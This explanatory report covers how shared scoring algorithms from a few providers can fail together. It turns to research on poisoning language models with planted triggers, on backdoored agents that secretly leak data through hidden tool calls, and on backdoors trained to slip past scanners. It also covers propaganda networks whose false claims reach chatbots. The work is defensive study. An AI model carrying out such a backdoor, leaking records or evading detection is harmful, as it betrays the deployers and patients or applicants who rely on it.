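# Security of decision-assistance algorithms supplied by a few providers

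## How one algorithm's failure can reach many organisations

A shared decision-assistance algorithm is software that scores, ranks or recommends, and that many separate organisations use to make or inform their decisions. The company that builds or runs the software is the provider, and each organisation that uses it is a deployer. Banks, employers, hospitals and public bodies increasingly depend on a few providers, so a fault or an attack at one provider can change decisions at otherwise unconnected organisations.

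Credit scoring is the most familiar example. A scoring company turns a person's borrowing history into a number, and a lender compares that number with its own cut-off before approving a loan or setting an interest rate. Employers use similar software to rank job applicants, or to reject some before a recruiter reads their applications. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of HireVue, a hiring software vendor that had 700 corporate customers in 2021, including over 30% of the Fortune 100. A hospital might use software that estimates from patients' records who is likely to develop a dangerous infection and recommends a test. In all three settings a person may still make the final decision, but that is a safeguard only if the person has other information to check the score against.

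*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. Bommasani and colleagues widened it to cover algorithms that are similar because their makers built them from the same components. The wider sense matters more for security, since two banks that buy from different vendors can still depend on the same component.

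### What organisations can share

In the simplest case, many organisations use a single model that gives the same person the same score everywhere. A vendor may instead tune a separate model for each client, but the clients still share the vendor's staff, passwords and update channel. Competing vendors may have adapted the same foundation model, a large model that one company trains and others adjust for many tasks. They may also have trained different models on the same data, built them with the same software library, or rented computers from the same hosting company.

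Different layers pass on different faults. An outage at the hosting company stops all scoring, while corrupted training data changes the scores without interrupting the service.

Early evidence is mixed on how far shared parts lead to shared mistakes. Bommasani and colleagues found that models trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often. Sharing a foundation model did not always have this effect. Training only a small final layer on top of an unchanged model produced more uniform failures than adjusting the whole model. The same concern arises inside a single organisation. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call it "monoculture collapse" when several AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) rely on similar models and so go wrong on the same inputs.

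Concentration, the dependence of many deployers on few providers, is distinct from correlated failure, in which systems fail on the same cases more often than independent systems would, whoever supplies them. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500, roughly the level above which a market counts as very concentrated. Detecting correlated failure requires an independence baseline, the rate of joint failure expected if each system failed independently. If two lenders each misjudge 2% of applicants and their errors are independent, both will misjudge the same applicant 0.04% of the time. If both use one algorithm in the same way, the figure is 2%, or fifty times the baseline. Researchers have measured correlated failure in one vendor's screening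 at 156 employers and in AI models from competing companies.

### Why there are few providers

Cost is the obvious reason many organisations use the same few providers. Collecting the data and building the model is expensive, but serving one more customer is comparatively cheap, so a provider can spread the expense across many customers, which a bank building its own model cannot do.

Accuracy can lead deployers to choose the same algorithm even when this leaves all of them worse off. Kleinberg and Raghavan modelled two firms that each hire one candidate from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use a single vendor's ranking, which is more accurate than either human's but identical for both firms. If both use the vendor, the firm that hires second has to take the second candidate on the list, whereas an independent ranking would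 have assessed the remaining candidates afresh.

The theorem needs two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, a ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. A less accurate rival must also leave better candidates behind. If both conditions hold, there is always some accuracy, higher than the humans', at which each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, although both would hire better people on average if neither used it. The proof starts from the accuracy at which a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does equally well with the algorithm or a human evaluator. With a human evaluator, the firm does better if its rival also uses one, because that rival makes more mistakes and leaves better people in the pool. Two firms with human evaluators therefore hire better people than two firms with the algorithm. If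 the algorithm becomes very slightly more accurate, each firm strictly prefers it, but both still hire worse people than if neither used it.

The loss in this model occurs without any malfunction or attack, and it may be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives a tight bound on the loss in a hiring market with shared advice. It concludes that monoculture in such a market does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare, but leaves the question open for other models. Raghavan himself has since co-written a defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), which points out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of applicants go without one whether or not employers share an algorithm.

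Convenience can also lead many people to depend on the same thing, as it did in corn farming. Producing hybrid corn seed requires removing the tassels, the pollen-bearing tops, from one of the two parent lines. A trait known as Texas male-sterile cytoplasm made that work unnecessary. By the 1960s, most corn in the US corn belt came from seed produced with this trait, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm Corn* (2025).

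### From corn to computers to credit

In 1970 a new strain of fungus, exceptionally virulent on corn with the Texas trait, destroyed about 16% of the US crop, a loss of roughly $8 billion in today's money. The epidemic prompted a group of scientists to write *Genetic Vulnerability of Major Crops*, the 1972 report to which the National Academies trace wider concern about uniform crops. Most corn hybrids shared the vulnerable component, much as competing vendors' products can share one foundation model.

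Textbooks have often described this epidemic as a catastrophic mistake by the seed industry. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* argues more mildly that the trait improved efficiency, that the epidemic was unusually bad luck, and that public researchers resolved it so fast that it lasted a single year. Both readings can be right, because a choice that was sensible for each seed company still left most of the crop exposed to one fungus.

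Computer security specialists took up the farming comparison in the early 2000s, most prominently Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) in *CyberInsecurity*. Geer and colleagues criticised Microsoft, whose Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. Their most useful point is that redundancy is different from diversity. A spare machine protects against a random breakdown, but gives little protection against a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, if it has the same flaw as the original. Writers on finance later applied the comparison to credit assessment, arguing that lenders' methods had converged and then failed together when the economy worsened.

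Hedden and Raghavan are right that a quick comparison with agriculture should not settle the matter. Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, set out some of the analogy's limits in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He observed that the virulent Storm worm infected between 1 and 10 million computers out of more than a billion possible victims. Computers with the same operating system sit behind different firewalls and run different antivirus programs, so their defences vary in a way that those of genetically identical potatoes do not. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) defends a monoculture combined with automated diversity, in which software varies the internal details of each copy so that an attack on one may not work on the next. This remedy only partly suits scoring algorithms. It can make a break-in harder to repeat, but every copy still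 computes the same score, even when that score is wrong.

### Sabotage, breach and accident

A common-mode failure occurs when one cause makes several systems fail at the same time. When organisations share an algorithm, that cause may be sabotaged data, a breach of the provider or an accident, and deployers need different protection against each.

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from to change its behaviour. The attacker may aim to make the model worse in general or to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. If the provider gathers its data from public sources, the attacker may not need access to the provider's computers.

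An intruder who gains access to a provider's systems can copy the records that deployers have sent, shut the service down, or tamper with the model or its updates. If the service stops, the damage depends heavily on substitutability, which is how quickly and fully a deployer can replace the provider.

An algorithm can fail by accident, without an attacker. An engineer may mislabel a field, an update may contain a bug, or the world may change so that old patterns no longer predict anything. Some of these accidents are silent failures, in which the system keeps running but its outputs are wrong. Deployers notice an outage within minutes, but a silent failure can last until somebody compares the scores with what they should have been. A staged rollout, in which the provider first releases a change to a small share of users, is a good way to catch a faulty update. It would do much less against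 a backdoor, because the model behaves normally until the trigger arrives.

### A worked example with 100 lenders

Suppose that 100 lenders each face a 2% chance per year that their credit-scoring algorithm fails severely. In one case, each lender has its own algorithm and the failures are independent. In the other, all 100 use the same algorithm, which has the same 2% chance of failing but would fail for every lender at once.

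| In one year | 100 independent algorithms | One shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of lenders failing | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that at least one fails | 87% | 2% |
| Chance that ten or more fail | about 1 in 29,000 | 2% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | effectively zero | 2% |
| Expected harm, if harm equals the number failing | 2 | 2 |
| Expected harm, if harm equals the square of that number | about 6 | 200 |

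The average number of failures per year is the same in both cases. Independent lenders have at least one failure among them in most years but almost never have many in the same year, while lenders that share an algorithm all fail together in one year out of 50, on average, and have no failures in the other years.

The last row uses the standard identity that the expected square of a number equals its variance plus the square of its mean. For independent lenders, the variance is 100 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 1.96 and the squared mean is 4, so the expected harm is 5.96. For the shared algorithm, it is 0.02 × 100² = 200. To match the independent lenders' expected harm, the shared provider would have to cut its yearly chance of failure to about 0.06%. It would then be roughly 34 times safer than a single lender's own system, with one failure in about 1,700 years instead of one in 50.

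This calculation assumes that harm grows with the square of the number of failures. There is reason to expect harm to grow faster than the number of failures, because an applicant whom one lender wrongly rejects can go to another, unless all the lenders make the same mistake. But the calculation doesn't show how much faster. If harm grows with the power 1.5 instead of 2, the provider needs to be only about six times safer. If harm is proportional to the number of failures, any improvement is enough, and a shared provider that fails half as often as the lenders would have done halves the expected harm. The case against sharing therefore depends largely on how steeply harm rises, which will differ between a mispriced loan and a missed infection.

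The example also assumes an extreme case for both separate and shared algorithms. Lenders' separate algorithms are rarely fully independent, for the reasons given above, which weakens the case for using them. A shared fault need not reach every lender. If local checks or a staged rollout limited each failure to 17 lenders, the shared algorithm would be just as likely to fail, but it would do slightly less expected harm than the independent ones, even if harm grows with the square of the number of lenders affected.

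### Attackers and defenders both gain from scale

Attackers have a reason to target shared providers. An attacker who breaches a provider used by 100 lenders can exploit all of them at once, whereas 100 separate lenders would each require their own breach. If an attempt takes the same effort and is as likely to work in either case, the return from attacking the shared provider is 100 times as large.

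*On market concentration and cybersecurity risk* (Geer, Jardine and Leverett, 2020) treats cyber risk as the product of the chance that someone attacks, the chance that the attack succeeds, and the damage if it does. Concentration affects all three. The paper's example for the first is malware for personal computers, which for years overwhelmingly targeted Windows. It cites a formal model in which, if the systems are equally vulnerable, writing malware for Apple's Mac is not worth an attacker's time until the Mac has about a sixth of the market. When small deployers move to a large provider, they may therefore become less attractive targets themselves while making the provider a more attractive one.

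The provider, however, can spread the cost of defence over 100 customers. If each lender would have spent $50,000 a year on security, a provider that collects the same sum from each has $5 million a year to protect a single system, enough to employ specialists no small lender could afford. Geer and colleagues accept this advantage, noting that smaller financial firms suffer larger direct losses from cyber incidents than bigger ones, possibly because they invest less in security, and that an antivirus company with more users sees new malware sooner. Schneier similarly argues that one operating system locked down by experts is far more secure than two run by people who know each less well. He also argues that a mixed network is open to attacks on any of its parts, but this applies less to 100 separate lenders than to one organisation running several systems, because an attacker who breaks into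 one lender compromises only that lender.

Repeated attacks reduce the provider's advantage. A provider that repels 99% of attempts but faces 100 independent attempts in a year has a 63% chance of at least one breach. A lender that repels only 90% but faces a single attempt that year has a 10% chance. A provider can therefore be better at repelling each attempt and still be more likely to be breached over a year. The 100-lender example depends on the yearly probability.

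A provider with a large budget may not spend it well. Brolley, Cimon and Riordan (2020) modelled companies that hold financial clients' money and data and face the threat of cyber-attack. In their model, competition between providers lowered fees and spending on security, and could leave the system more vulnerable than a monopoly would. But the monopoly spent too little on security in small markets and too much in large ones, and clients still preferred several providers to one.

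## The 2025 experiment that poisoned language models with 250 documents

Providers spend most of their security budgets protecting their own computers, but those that build on a large language model (LLM) also depend on text written by strangers. Developers train these models on enormous collections of web pages that nobody reads in full and almost anyone can add to. An attacker who gets malicious text into one of these collections can change the model without breaking into any computers.

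Earlier research on this kind of data poisoning assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text, often 0.1%. Large models therefore seemed hard to poison, because 0.1% of their training text is more than most attackers could plant. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, challenged this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They found that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in every model they tried, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

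### How training plants a backdoor

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. During training, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that came next in the text slightly more probable. The software repeats this over billions of tokens.

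If a few hundred training documents contain an odd string of characters followed by nonsense, the model becomes slightly more likely to write nonsense after that string each time it trains on one of them. Ordinary text barely corrects this because it almost never contains the string. After enough repetitions, the model writes nonsense whenever the string appears and behaves normally otherwise.

This may be why extra clean text gives so little protection. A million more pages about cookery don't teach the model any other way to continue after the trigger. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution. Neither explanation is settled.

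Damage to a model's general quality, by contrast, depends on the share of its training text that is corrupted. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the training text and measured how much worse the model predicted clean text than an otherwise identical model trained only on clean text. The gap was roughly C × ε^a, where C and a are constants fitted to each model size and stage of training. If the gap depended smoothly on ε, a would normally be 2, so halving the corrupted share would cut the damage to a quarter. The fitted exponents were not whole numbers, but the damage still shrank as the share did. Adding clean text therefore dilutes this damage, but seems to do little against a backdoor.

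### 72 models with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each size received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training, so the largest received 260 billion tokens. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, to separate the effect of more text from the effect of model size. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

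The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish when its input contained the trigger.

To test for this, the researchers gave the models the openings of 300 unfamiliar documents, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what the models wrote next. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 50 is like picking each token from 50 equally likely options. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded, and the researchers counted it as a successful attack.

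With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. Models of different sizes also developed the backdoor after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents, most consistently in the runs with 500.

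"Near-constant" is a fair but slightly loose description. The experiment tested only three doses, so the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 250 documents, and it could vary with model size within that range. The similar timing across sizes makes a large variation unlikely.

The same team tested fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model to a task. Fine-tuning matters more for most vendors of decision tools, because they are more likely to adapt somebody else's model than to train their own. In one test, the team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German when its input contained a trigger. With 50 to 90 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time, whether the fine-tuning set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

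For another model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, they planted a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests, and fitted a formula to the results:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the total number of examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples among 1,000 and about 34 among 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit the same data points, so the very slow growth in the number of poisoned examples needed is more reliable than the exact figures.

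### Gibberish is a long way from a biased decision

A lender whose software returned gibberish would notice at once and pass the application to a person. An attacker would usually gain more from a plausible wrong answer, such as a credit limit that is slightly too high or advice to skip a test. Anthropic claims the finding only for simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour, and the researchers leave open whether more complex behaviour would take more documents.

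The experiment is relevant to tools built on language models, such as software that ranks CVs or summarises a patient's notes for a doctor. It does not directly apply to conventional credit scores, which providers calculate from borrowers' records rather than from web pages.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of a subtle bias. The researchers planted text that favoured one of two rivals (Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, Pfizer over Moderna) in the training data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement praising the favoured company than to the same statement with the names swapped. The largest model did so 52.5% of the time without planted text, 63.7% when planted text made up 0.001% of the training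 tokens, and 71.5% when it made up 0.1%.

Most of the bias faded after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to answer requests. The largest model then favoured the planted company 54.0% of the time at the highest dose, against 51.3% for its clean counterpart. This gap could be due to chance, since there were only 20 test pairs for each rivalry. If the gap were real and carried over into decisions, which Graf and colleagues did not test, it would change about 26,000 of every million close choices. A bias too small for any single deployer to notice could therefore matter at a provider that serves hundreds of deployers.

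Another open question is whether the result holds for the leading commercial models, which are much larger than any in the 250-document experiment. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also stresses this limit. The number of poisoned documents needed stayed steady from 600 million to 13 billion parameters and may well stay steady in larger models, but the experiment can't establish that.

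### Whether later training removes the backdoor

Before releasing a model, developers usually train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which might remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test a realistic version of this later training on the models they had poisoned to produce gibberish.

The researchers simulated corrective training for the backdoor that switched a model's language to German, by training poisoned models on German questions with English answers. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples brought it below 30% without eliminating it. These results are encouraging, but the corrective examples targeted exactly the behaviour the researchers had planted. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted can't choose examples this way.

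*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a fuller test with a worse result. The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, up to 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The poisoned data was meant to make the models run a command of the attacker's choosing when a prompt contained a trigger. After the clean training, the largest model did so at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the prompts containing the trigger, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest.

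Those rates are for a trigger consisting of a folder path that contains a company's name, which could occur naturally in the victim's files. With a rare string as the trigger, the largest model's rate was only 10.5%. Counting an attack as successful if at least one of 32 attempts works also makes it look more effective, although an attacker does get many attempts if the target uses the agent all day.

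Hu and colleagues also used much more poisoned text than the 2025 experiment did. A share of 0.1% is 100 million tokens, more than 200 times the amount in 250 documents. But the largest model still ran the command on some prompts when the share was 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, close to the 2025 amount. All three model sizes trained on the same amount of text, so the results suggest that bigger models are easier to backdoor but don't show whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as the training text grows.

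Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with size, as their larger models lost more of the planted preference. This may be because a general preference affects everyday answers, which instruction tuning keeps changing, whereas clean training never activates a rule tied to a trigger and so doesn't correct it. The two teams used different models and training text, so this explanation remains a guess.

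A vendor can also acquire a backdoor by downloading a poisoned model. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters for anyone to run or alter, so an attacker can poison a copy and offer it to others. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an open-weight agent fine-tuned to send data out through a hidden tool call when the system's date falls in 2026. The user sees the same answer either way, so a hospital could check every recommendation from such an agent and find nothing wrong while the agent leaked patients' records.

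The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. When they outnumbered the clean ones, the agent began to misbehave even without the trigger. This puts a practical limit on how many an attacker can use, since a backdoor that affects behavior on ordinary inputs is much easier to find.

### Medical misinformation needs no trigger

In January 2025, nine months before the 250-document result, *Nature Medicine* published *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, a study of a harm closer to real decisions. Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular collection of training text, by replacing 0.001% of its tokens with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered text were more likely to produce harmful medical content.

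That share is about six times what 250 documents made up in the training data of the largest model in the later experiment. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the later experiment tested a single trigger and the earlier one tested false claims that could surface in answer to any relevant question. Together, they do not show that 250 documents can corrupt a medical model.

The corrupted models did as well as clean ones on the standard medical benchmarks, even though falsehoods that need no trigger should in principle be easier to catch, since a tester only has to ask about the right subject. A benchmark can reveal a planted falsehood only if some of its questions depend on the altered facts. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports much the same benchmark result for models fine-tuned on poisoned advice about vaccines, drugs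 and tests.

Alber and colleagues proposed checking the model's answers instead, by comparing them with a database of established biomedical relationships. The check caught about 90% of the harmful content, and it works without anyone having to find the poisoned training data first. The approach suits medicine because many medical facts are already recorded. A lender has no such database to show whether a particular applicant will repay, and may wait years to find out.

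### One poisoning can reach every deployer

A shared provider is as attractive a target for poisoning as for a break-in. If a larger provider trains on more text but an attacker still needs only 250 documents, the effort per victim falls as the provider grows. Poisoning a provider that serves 100 lenders would take 2.5 documents per lender, and poisoning one that serves 1,000 would take 0.25. Larger training collections also draw on more web pages, any of which an attacker might be able to alter.

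However, 250 is the number of documents that must reach the final training data, and most planted text never does. Graf and colleagues estimated that if an attacker tried to leave comments across the web, about 0.13% of the pages would end up in training data with the comment intact. At that rate, 250 documents would take roughly 190,000 attempts. They think automated posting could make that many, though they simulated the process rather than posting on real sites.

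After planting the text, the attacker still needs the backdoor to survive any tuning the vendor does and the trigger to appear in a deployer's inputs. Scoring software that accepts only numbers in fixed fields can't receive an odd string of characters, but a tool that reads cover letters or clinical notes accepts almost any text.

An attacker could conceivably use a naturally occurring trigger, like the one Hu and colleagues studied, to target a single organisation through a backdoor in a shared model. If the trigger were common at that organisation and rare elsewhere, the backdoor could affect that organisation alone. Other deployers would see normal results, which would be misleading evidence that the model was safe.

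Competing developers who collect the same web pages can take in the same poisoned documents, and the extra clean text in a larger collection would not protect a model. Training separate models on separate data and combining their answers by vote is a more direct remedy. The shared provider's advantage in defence applies here too, because finding and repairing one poisoned model protects all its customers. If a hundred lenders had each downloaded the same poisoned model, each would have to discover the problem itself or be told about it.

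### How developers look for poison, and what they miss

Data-origin records list where each piece of training text came from and when the developer collected it. They let a developer exclude sources it doesn't trust and, if an attack is discovered, identify which models were trained on the affected text. Graf and colleagues suggest using this information to give less weight to pages with open comment forms, and comparing copies of a page over time to spot text that users have added.

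But knowing where a text came from does not show that it is true, and a respected website can carry a stranger's comment. The original developer's records are also of limited use to a vendor that adapts the finished model and cannot see them.

Filters remove text that looks like rubbish. Graf and colleagues ran pages with planted comments through the filters behind Dolma 3, an openly documented training collection, and 5.5% survived, compared with 7.2% when the pages had their original comments. This small difference is unsurprising, since the filters assess whole documents and the planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words. Some developers also have a model rewrite the training text. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims. These methods therefore work better against gibberish, which the 2025 experiment used,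 than against plausible false claims.

After training, a developer can search a model's parameters for a trigger without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, did this with two small language models and recovered part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. The method failed on eight models trained with a penalty that disguised the trigger, which shows that an attacker who knows how a scanner works can train a model to evade it. Traces of the trigger did remain at individual places in those models' parameters.

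According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a Microsoft scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The detection result is strong, but the evidence about false alarms is weaker, because zero out of 13 is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 20%.

Other searches get close to a trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a search on a model whose trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The search ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, but none of them set off the backdoor. Those phrases would give an investigator a valuable lead, but an automatic test that only checked for bad behaviour would have passed the model.

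Deployers can also check whether each incoming input causes unusual activity inside the model. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) measured how often several such detectors ranked an input with a trigger as more suspicious than a normal one, where guessing would score 50%. Once the models had learned a simple trigger well, every detector scored above 94%. With a complex trigger that depended on context, two standard detectors did little better than guessing, while the paper's own method was nearly perfect. *BackFlush* (2026) argues that most detection methods assume narrow, explicit triggers and so fail to generalise to misinformation.

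Deployers are most familiar with held-out tests, which use cases kept back from training. These tests are good at finding errors that affect ordinary cases, but they are almost useless against a backdoor because the tester would have to include the trigger by luck. If a trigger occurs in one input per million, a random test of 10,000 inputs has about a 1% chance of containing it. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on general tests after their first round of training, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

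A clean model can still give altered results if somebody tampers with the files around it. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) left the parameters and training data untouched but changed the settings file and the wrapper, the code that prepares requests and formats answers. They found across 15 models that the altered files could change what users saw. They compare the risk to past software attacks in which one modified component reached thousands of systems. Many developers cryptographically sign a model's parameters so that a deployer can confirm it received what the developer released. Checking only the parameters would miss this kind of tampering, so a deployer needs to verify the wrapper and settings too.

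## False material published for many AI assistants to read

In the 250-document experiment, researchers poisoned models they had trained for the purpose. Outside the laboratory, at least two campaigns publish corrupted material where many AI companies will collect it. The Pravda network posts huge numbers of pro-Russian articles, and Poison Fountain asks website owners to serve faulty text to crawlers, the programs that gather pages for AI developers. There is little evidence that either campaign has changed a model through its training, but the danger is better documented for assistants that search the web while composing an answer.

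### The Pravda network

The Pravda network began in April 2022, and Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed it in February 2024. A year later it had about 150 websites aimed at 49 countries, according to *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The Pravda sites only republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin commentators, in dozens of languages.

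The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network published 20,273 articles every 48 hours, or roughly 3.6 million a year. Pulse Z reports an estimate by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, of about 6,000 articles a day in 2024, or 2.2 million a year, and a later peak of 23,000 a day.

Hardly anybody reads the articles. One of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. This low readership is the main reason researchers suspect that the articles are meant for machines, but it is circumstantial evidence. There is more direct evidence of intent for a different Russian operation, the Social Design Agency. Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, relaying a Bloomberg investigation, describes leaked plans for about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, with monthly edits intended partly to "train" six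 AI platforms.

One way an article from the Pravda network can reach an assistant is through training data. If a developer's crawler copies the article into a training collection, the model may learn its claims as it learns anything else, and removing the page later won't undo that. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers excluded the network's sites from its training data for this reason.

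The other way is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the assistant queries a search engine, adds the pages it finds to the model's input and has the model write an answer from them. A page can affect answers as soon as the search engine lists it. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) points out that assistants need retrieval for recent news because the events happened after training ended. Respectable sites can also pass on the false material. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Wikipedia articles that cited Pravda pages.

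An article's date can sometimes show whether a chatbot found it through a live search. One chatbot told NewsGuard that Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, and cited a Pravda article from 20 February 2025. NewsGuard published its results on 6 March, so the article was at most two weeks old when the chatbot cited it, and had almost certainly come from a live search.

### Two audits, seven weeks apart

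NewsGuard asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread. It put each claim to them as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request written to extract misinformation. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got far less alarming results from a re-test on 22 April. They entered each of 13 prompts into four chatbots, four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Five prompts came from NewsGuard, three concerned widely debunked claims, and five copied obscure details from Pravda stories.

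| | NewsGuard's audit | Academic re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4, all from brands in NewsGuard's audit |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| What counted as repeating a claim | Stating it as fact, or with only a caveat | Confirming it |
| Answers repeating a false claim | 33.55% | 5% |
| Answers linking to Pravda pages | 12% | 8% |

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda links to data voids, topics with so few reliable pages that a search returns poor sources. All 34 answers with Pravda links were responses to NewsGuard's prompts or the obscure prompts, and none were responses to prompts about the three widely debunked claims.

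This fits the data-void explanation well, but it doesn't rule out a deliberate campaign. Alyukov and colleagues argue that a network trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on niche subjects, whereas Pravda republishes almost everything. But republishing almost everything will fill many voids without targeting any of them. An invented event also starts out as a data void, because honest reporters have no reason to write about it.

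Neither audit reveals much about what the chatbots learned in training, since most of them could search the web. *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) describes an Estonian benchmark that tests this better by running models without web search. A bad answer on the benchmark could still come from any pro-Russian text in the training data, not necessarily from Pravda's.

### What could explain the gap

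Prompt wording is one likely cause. A third of NewsGuard's prompts (150) were attempts to extract misinformation, so they could account for nearly all of the 151 failures. They probably don't, because six of the ten chatbots repeated the false claim when asked the leading question "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" Truth Social, Trump's social network, was never available in Ukraine. The re-test asked "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which makes it easier to answer no. The appendix *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) shows no Pravda links for that version.

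NewsGuard also scored more strictly, counting an answer as a failure if it repeated the claim and only urged caution. The choice of chatbots probably matters less. If the four brands in the re-test had failed only 5% of the time in NewsGuard's audit, the other six would have had to fail about 53% of the time to produce the audit's overall failure rate.

Some of the gap could be real improvement. Providers had seven weeks to react to the bad publicity, and by then a search could find NewsGuard's own report, which debunked several of the claims.

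The re-test's 416 answers also provide less evidence than 416 independent answers would, because three of the chatbots gave nearly the same verdict each time they saw a prompt. The result therefore depends heavily on which 13 prompts the researchers chose. If one more of those prompts had fooled every chatbot every time, the failure rate would have risen from 5% to about 13%.

The two audits differ much more on how often chatbots repeated Pravda's claims than on how often they linked to it. This suggests that wording and scoring explain more of the gap in repeated claims than any change in what the chatbots retrieved. Counting links is a poor way to measure false answers, because in the re-test Google's Gemini gave about two-thirds of the false answers while Microsoft's Copilot produced nearly all the Pravda links.

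### Audits in 2026

In July 2026 NewsGuard repeated the exercise with the US broadcaster NPR, this time without prompts designed to extract misinformation. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that six chatbots answered 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods and debunked them about three-quarters of the time. The chatbots failed less often than the first page of ordinary search results. The AI summaries that search engines place above those results failed most often.

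Demos, a British think tank, drew 50 narratives from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a different Russian operation that poses as a human rights group (Euronews, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU sanctioned outlet*, 2026). Of 3,000 answers from five models, 16.6% served the operation's aim, according to *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026), a summary by a co-author of the Demos report. A critique, flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, accepts that figure but disputes that the operation deliberately built its sites for AI models.

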